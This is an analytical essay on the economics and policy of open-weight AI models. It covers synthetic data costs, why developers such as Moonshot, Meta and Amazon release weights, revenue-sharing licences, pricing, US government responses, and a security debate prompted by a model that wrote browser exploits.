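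Checking synthetic data is fairly easy in programming and mathematics, where tests and proof checkers are cheap, accurate and available to everyone. It is harder in business strategy or fiction, where the checker is usually another model or a paid expert. Even in mathematics, a model used as a checker can fail. *Spend Wisely* (2025) describes a model that trained on its own solutions after a second model had scored and filtered them. When the model generated the same amount of data each round, it improved at first and then got worse. Generating more each round mostly kept it improving, but one such schedule doubled the amount every time, which soon becomes expensive.

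Law falls in between. Nvidia made its legal training data from regulations, court decisions and contracts, including contracts that people had already annotated. A Qwen model wrote many of the questions and, for federal regulations, also judged the answers. Adding this material to the last 100 billion tokens of a training run raised a small model's average on LegalBench, a collection of legal tests, from 64.6 to 74.7. Some of the data closely resembled LegalBench tasks, so part of the gain may be familiarity with the format. Unlike writing a good contract, most of those tasks also have definite answers, such as whether a clause limits liability.

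The leaders have a clearer advantage in such subjects. They can pay more experts to write marking schemes, their models are the best available judges, and millions of customers show them which answers were useful. A follower can use a strong open-weight model as the judge, but repeated training would tend to reproduce that model's errors.

### Who can afford it

Generation is cheap when the generator is small. Tramel adds its cost to that of training:

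C = 6ND + 2GS

The first term is the usual training compute. In the second, G is the size of the generator and S is the number of tokens it writes. If DeepSeek had used a small generator with 3 billion active parameters to write all 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro, that would have added 2% to the pretraining compute, or about 4% if the generator also read an equal amount of source text. A generator as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro would have added about 70% for the writing alone. So it matters a great deal to followers that small generators are good enough.

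Rewriting text to make training data also costs little. Hugging Face's rewritten collection, FinePhrase, has 486 billion tokens and took about 14,700 GPU-hours on H100 chips, which would cost roughly $40,000 to rent. At the same rate, 10 trillion tokens would cost less than $1 million.

Many followers don't have to pay even that, because Nvidia gives away most of its synthetic data and many of its reinforcement learning environments. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose web text came mostly from Nvidia's collections. Morcos says that Arcee AI, an American start-up, trained its open model Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens refined from public datasets, without using any closed model. He says the whole programme cost less than $20 million, including salaries. Morcos's company prepared the data, so he has a reason to praise the result.

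Free data can come with conditions. Nvidia used Qwen and DeepSeek models to generate one of its datasets, and *EngGPT2* (2026) notes that anyone who releases a model trained on it must follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licence terms. Following them is a minor burden compared with losing access to Claude or GPT.

The advantage shifts to the leaders when a model has to learn from its own attempts. Suppose a model solves a type of task 1% of the time. With 16 attempts per task, it gets at least one success to learn from on 15% of the tasks. A developer with ten times the compute could run 160 attempts per task and would get at least one success on 80%. Published environments give followers' models tasks to practise on, but followers still need the chips to run the attempts.

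Cheap rewriting of existing text, like repeated passes over it, would help the leaders most, because they run short of text first. If rewritten text were as good as new text, it would restore the lead that a shared shortage took away in the earlier worked example. It probably isn't that good, since it contains few new facts, and nobody has published a test of how many rewritings of the same page remain useful at the scale of a frontier model. The more useful these rewritings are, the less a shortage of text would help followers catch up.

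## Why developers release weights, and whether they will continue

The lag between open-weight and proprietary models depends on publishing decisions as well as research. If Anthropic put the weights of Claude Fable 5.2 online, the lag would immediately fall to zero, though no open developer would have trained a better model. A decision to stop publishing could widen it just as abruptly. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on Raschka's index. If Moonshot AI had withheld that model's weights, the best open-weight model on Raschka's list would have been Amazon's Ergo, about 177 days behind, and the lag would have been nearly three months longer.

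In the Epoch AI essay, Ho says that government strategy, chief executives' beliefs and business incentives determine who publishes weights. Ho thinks these factors are probably even harder to predict than the growth of compute, because companies keep changing their minds.

### What a developer gains

A new company needs users more than it needs to protect its model. Lambert argues in Interconnects that most Chinese laboratories, like OpenAI and Anthropic, mainly want to build the strongest model they can. They began publishing weights because it brought adoption, attention and feedback, especially from developers around San Francisco. American companies that would not send private data to a server in Beijing could still run a Chinese model on their own machines.

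Amazon and Nvidia have a different motive because they make money when people run models, no matter who built them. Customers can download Amazon's Ergo, but the fastest version is available only from Amazon. Ergo produces over 400 tokens a second on Amazon's standard service and 2,200 in a "Turbo" mode that uses the company's own new chips, Millward reports. Customers had also asked Amazon for an open-weight model from an American provider, according to *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026).

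Releasing a model for free also hurts competitors that sell access to their own. IDC points out that even companies that never use an open model can press their AI suppliers for lower prices by threatening to switch to it. This suits a company like Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising and loses little when the price of AI falls.

Governments also have reasons to encourage publication. In July 2026, the week Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that China's AI industry would remain committed to open source and to spreading the technology around the world. Lambert knew of no earlier public comment on open-source AI by a senior Chinese leader. He thinks China's economic planners want wide adoption first and profits later, as with cars and solar panels. He also expects the government to step in if it considers a model dangerous, so Xi's support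 doesn't guarantee that every future model will be open.

### What it costs when others sell the model

A hosting company can download a model and sell access to it without having paid to train it. If hosts compete with each other, they can push the price down towards the cost of running the chips, which leaves nothing for the developer's research.

Most customers need a company to host the model for them. The download of Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes, according to TechNews' *Moonshot AI Opens Kimi K3 Model Weights* (2026), so just holding the model in memory takes 20 H100 chips. At $2.50 to $3 per chip per hour, renting those chips costs about half a million dollars a year. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens the model reads and $15 per million it writes. A job that reads a million tokens and writes 200,000 costs $6, so a customer would need to run more than 200 such jobs every day before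 renting became cheaper.

Moonshot has used its licence to claim part of the income of companies that host K3. Any company that sells access to K3 must negotiate a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi Asks Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a 30% Share*. In August, Reuters reported that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds (The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*). Amazon began offering K3 on 21 September under a revenue-sharing agreement, and Alibaba's cloud has a similar one, according to Lü's *Kimi's Revenue-Sharing Model with Overseas Cloud Companies Takes Effect* (2026).

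Suppose a customer spends $100 on K3. At a 30% share, Moonshot gets $30 and needs no chips of its own. If it served the customer directly and the computing cost $50, it would keep the other $50. Direct sales pay better as long as computing costs less than 70% of the price. But when Moonshot has no spare chips, as in July, it couldn't make the sale itself, so the 30% is extra revenue.

Revenue sharing may not replace everything a developer loses by releasing weights. Moonshot and the American cloud companies were still negotiating over data access in August, and without that access Moonshot can't see where its model fails for their customers. Small hosts owe nothing under Moonshot's licence, and DeepSeek can't charge hosts at all under its MIT licence.

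Training costs are also rising. If the compute used for each new model grows fourfold a year and the price of compute falls by a third, the cost of training grows about 2.7 times a year, or sevenfold in two years. A company that can afford to give away a model that cost $50 million to train in 2026 would be giving away one that cost $350 million in 2028. Moonshot raised more than $2 billion in May 2026 and is preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. Its new shareholders may be less willing to let it give models away.

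### Developers that changed course

| Date | Developer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Meta | Publishes Llama 3.1 405B and commits itself to open models |
| June 2025 | Baidu | Publishes ERNIE 4.5, abandoning its commitment to closed models |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Publishes two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Spring 2026 | Meta | Launches Muse Spark as a proprietary model |
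| July 2026 | Alibaba | Promises the weights of Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters |
| 27 July 2026 | Moonshot AI | Publishes Kimi K3 |
| 15 October 2026 | Meta | Publishes Muse Spark Open |
| 1 December 2026 | Amazon | Publishes Ergo, after keeping its earlier Nova models closed |

Competition prompted at least one of these decisions. Baidu cited DeepSeek when it gave up on closed models, and several other Chinese laboratories began publishing weights after DeepSeek-R1.

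Meta has changed direction twice. Zuckerberg argued for open models in a 2024 essay, but Meta later reportedly discussed dropping Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, for a closed one. It then released Muse Spark as a proprietary model. *Meta to release new AI model’s weights* (Sunil, 2026) reported on 10 August that Meta would publish weights again, and it did so in October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes extra safety training and a licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets many developers use the model for free.

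Meta has only partly returned to releasing weights. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company had recently launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep proprietary. OpenAI's gpt-oss models were also much less capable than the best models it sold. A company that releases only its weaker models can help many users, but those releases can't close the gap with its own leading model.

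Alibaba used to follow a similar policy, offering its largest models only through its cloud. In April Ho saw signs that the company was becoming more closed. But three months later it promised to release the weights of a model nearly as large as K3. By late August, Reuters' sources said that Alibaba, like Moonshot, was seeking a share of revenue from major users of its new open model.

Moonshot has so far released weights by the dates it promised. When it launched K3 on 16 July, it said the weights would follow on the 27th, and *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) confirms that they did. Moonshot also released the K3.1 Pro weights by the promised date.

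Amazon and Thinking Machines are newer to releasing open-weight models. Amazon formed the team behind Ergo 11 months before the launch, according to Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*. Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, around July, and Amazon's tests included an open-weight successor, Inkling 2 Small. Ergo solved 65% of Amazon's private software tasks and Inkling 2 Small solved 51%, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5. The two companies make the supply of open models less dependent on China, but neither could yet replace Moonshot as the leading open-model developer on public benchmarks.

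### Prices and use

Open-weight models are usually cheaper than proprietary ones with similar scores. In a September report, Mozilla compared models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The best open model scored three points below the leading proprietary one at 60% of its price, and two points below Claude Fable 5 at 30% of that model's price. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and according to Tom's Hardware, its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but the scores and list prices come from other sources.

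If the 30% means that K3's price is 30% of Fable 5's, then Fable 5 cost about $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. The job that costs $6 with K3 would cost about $20 with Fable 5. thezvi suspected that K3 needs more tokens, which would shrink the saving. If it used twice as many, K3 would cost $12 for the job.

A model's price per token can be a misleading guide to what it costs to use. Ergo costs $1 per million tokens read and $3 per million written, a third to a fifth as much as K3. In Amazon's own software test, however, Ergo cost $1.41 per task, only about 10% less than Kimi K3.1 Pro at $1.58. Unless K3.1 Pro is much cheaper per token than K3 was, Ergo must use several times as many tokens as K3.1 Pro to do the same work.

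Competition between hosts hasn't pushed K3's price down much either. More than ten companies offered the model by late August, and Wallstreetcn found that several charged about the same as Moonshot. There is no evidence that Moonshot sets the hosts' prices, but a host that must hand over part of its revenue has less room to cut prices. DeepSeek raised its own prices on 16 August, multiplying the charge for written tokens by 2.3 to 4.6. Mozilla calls this the first increase in an open model's list price.

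Low prices have attracted many developers. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. In August 2026, an open model received the most requests there for the first time. DeepSeek took the lead from Google, which had held it for 51 weeks. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese.

OpenRouter's figures overstate open models' share of the whole market, because most people who use Claude or ChatGPT go directly to Anthropic or OpenAI. Mozilla's more balanced survey of about 1,400 developers found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Projects built on open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production. The most common complaint was the cost of computing, followed by concerns about security and compliance.

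Revenue is distributed very differently from OpenRouter's traffic. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in over $100 billion a year, roughly ten times as much as all of China's AI models. Open models have gained a large share of the price-sensitive work, but most of the money still goes to the companies with the best proprietary models.

### Whether cheap models starve frontier research

Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, argues that "open-weight models are inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress. Cheap alternatives reduce the profits the leading companies can put into their next models. They also make investors expect lower profits in future, so the companies find it harder to raise money.

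A modest price cut can take away a large part of the research budget. Suppose the $20 job costs Anthropic $8 in computing, leaving $12 for research and everything else. If competition from K3 forced the price down to $12, only $4 would be left. The 40% price cut would remove two-thirds of that money, unless lower prices brought in enough new customers to make up the loss.

Lambert accepts this reasoning but thinks the result is good for society. Cheaper models spread further, and businesses can adapt open ones to their specialized work. He expects this to take a long time but eventually to matter more than the tools the leading companies sell. Slower progress at the frontier would also give people more time to deal with new dangers, and no single company would control the technology. He doubts the effect is strong enough to keep OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable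 companies.

If Ball is right that cheap models slow the leaders, open developers can catch up more easily at first. But they would have less to copy later, because they learn from the leaders' discoveries and train on the outputs of the leaders' models. So far there is little sign of a slowdown, since Anthropic's spending on compute is still growing about fourfold a year.

### What the American government has done

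American officials have considered several ways to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Interconnects quotes an Axios report that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List. The department also circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-source models. Security agencies considered a public warning, and the White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

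Kimi K3 revived the debate in July 2026. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials were considering cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases instead of an outright ban. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist.

Twenty-five technology companies and organizations responded with an open letter arguing that American leadership in AI depends on a strong supply of open models (Prior, 2026, *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI*). The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Dell and IBM, several of which sell the chips, servers or cloud services that people need to run such models. Google, xAI and Anthropic did not sign.

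In early August the White House decided to exempt open models from a new voluntary scheme under which companies submit their most advanced models for government safety review (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption as covering American open models. The Chinese news site Guancha said Bloomberg had reported that officials told companies it covered Chinese ones too. The exemption was a setback for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for mandatory review of both open and proprietary models.

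The White House hasn't given open models special support either. Stan (2026), *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, points out that they are missing from its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security. Zhou found that by mid-October the government had relied on procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors instead of the Entity List.

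The government has acted more firmly on chips, with the November rule on remote access (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Chips are a more practical target than weights, which nobody can recall once released. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints. The new rule leaves Chinese companies free to publish their models but makes it harder for them to train good ones.

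Blacklisting Moonshot would come too late to stop the spread of K3, but it could end the company's income from American clouds and so weaken its reason to publish the next model.

### The security case for withholding weights

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could write attacks on the Firefox browser. Firefox's source code is public, so a security fix can become visible before users receive it. Anyone who reads the fix can work out the flaw and attack people who still have the old version. GLM-5.3 wrote attacks this way for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

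The maker of a proprietary model could close an attacker's account or tell the police, but Z.ai can do neither when the attacker runs GLM-5.3 on private machines.

Lambert replies that the lag itself provides protection. He calls it "an incredibly safe equilibrium" when people can use the best models only under their makers' control for several months before similar open ones appear. Defenders can use that time to find and fix weaknesses. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber skills, which gave defenders that long to prepare for a model of its ability. Lambert also thinks banning Chinese models in the United States would leave Americans with guarded models while attackers elsewhere used unguarded ones. In July he believed that even publishing Claude Mythos would have done relatively minor harm, though he expects stronger models to be more dangerous.

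The Firefox result shows a limit to this protection. Six months of warning helps defenders fix old flaws, but these attacks started from newly published fixes, each of which revealed a flaw still present in users' browsers. A longer lag wouldn't solve that. Browser makers would have to deliver updates sooner after publishing the code, or publish the code later. Lambert himself says that three, six or nine months is a very short time to prepare.

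His argument also depends on open models staying behind. He thinks publishing a model with abilities no other model has would carry serious risks. If he is right, an open developer that reached the frontier first would have a good reason to hold back its weights, at least for a while. Open releases might therefore always lag behind proprietary ones, even if open developers became equally skilled.

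### Who is likely to keep publishing

Amazon and Nvidia have the most secure reasons to keep releasing weights, because open models help them sell chips and computing. But Amazon also earns money by selling access to Claude, so it has little need for Ergo to beat Claude. Moonshot has a stronger model but weaker finances. If cloud companies pay it well, releasing weights could become a business in itself. If they don't, or if the US government cuts off those payments, Moonshot's new shareholders will probably press it to stop releasing weights and only sell access to its models.

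A developer can also keep its promise to publish weights but do so later. Mozilla reports that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. If prices keep falling at that rate and sales volume stays level, a model earns 42% of its lifetime revenue in the first six months. Delaying publication protects this early revenue and leaves more time for safety work. Moonshot waited 11 days to publish K3's weights and 12 days to publish K3.1 Pro's. Had it waited three months longer with K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December would have been about six months behind instead of three.

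Most current developers will probably keep releasing weights through 2027, but with stricter licences and longer delays. The supply of good open models looks fairly secure because so many companies now have a reason to provide them, though the supply of the very best models looks less secure because it still depends heavily on Moonshot.
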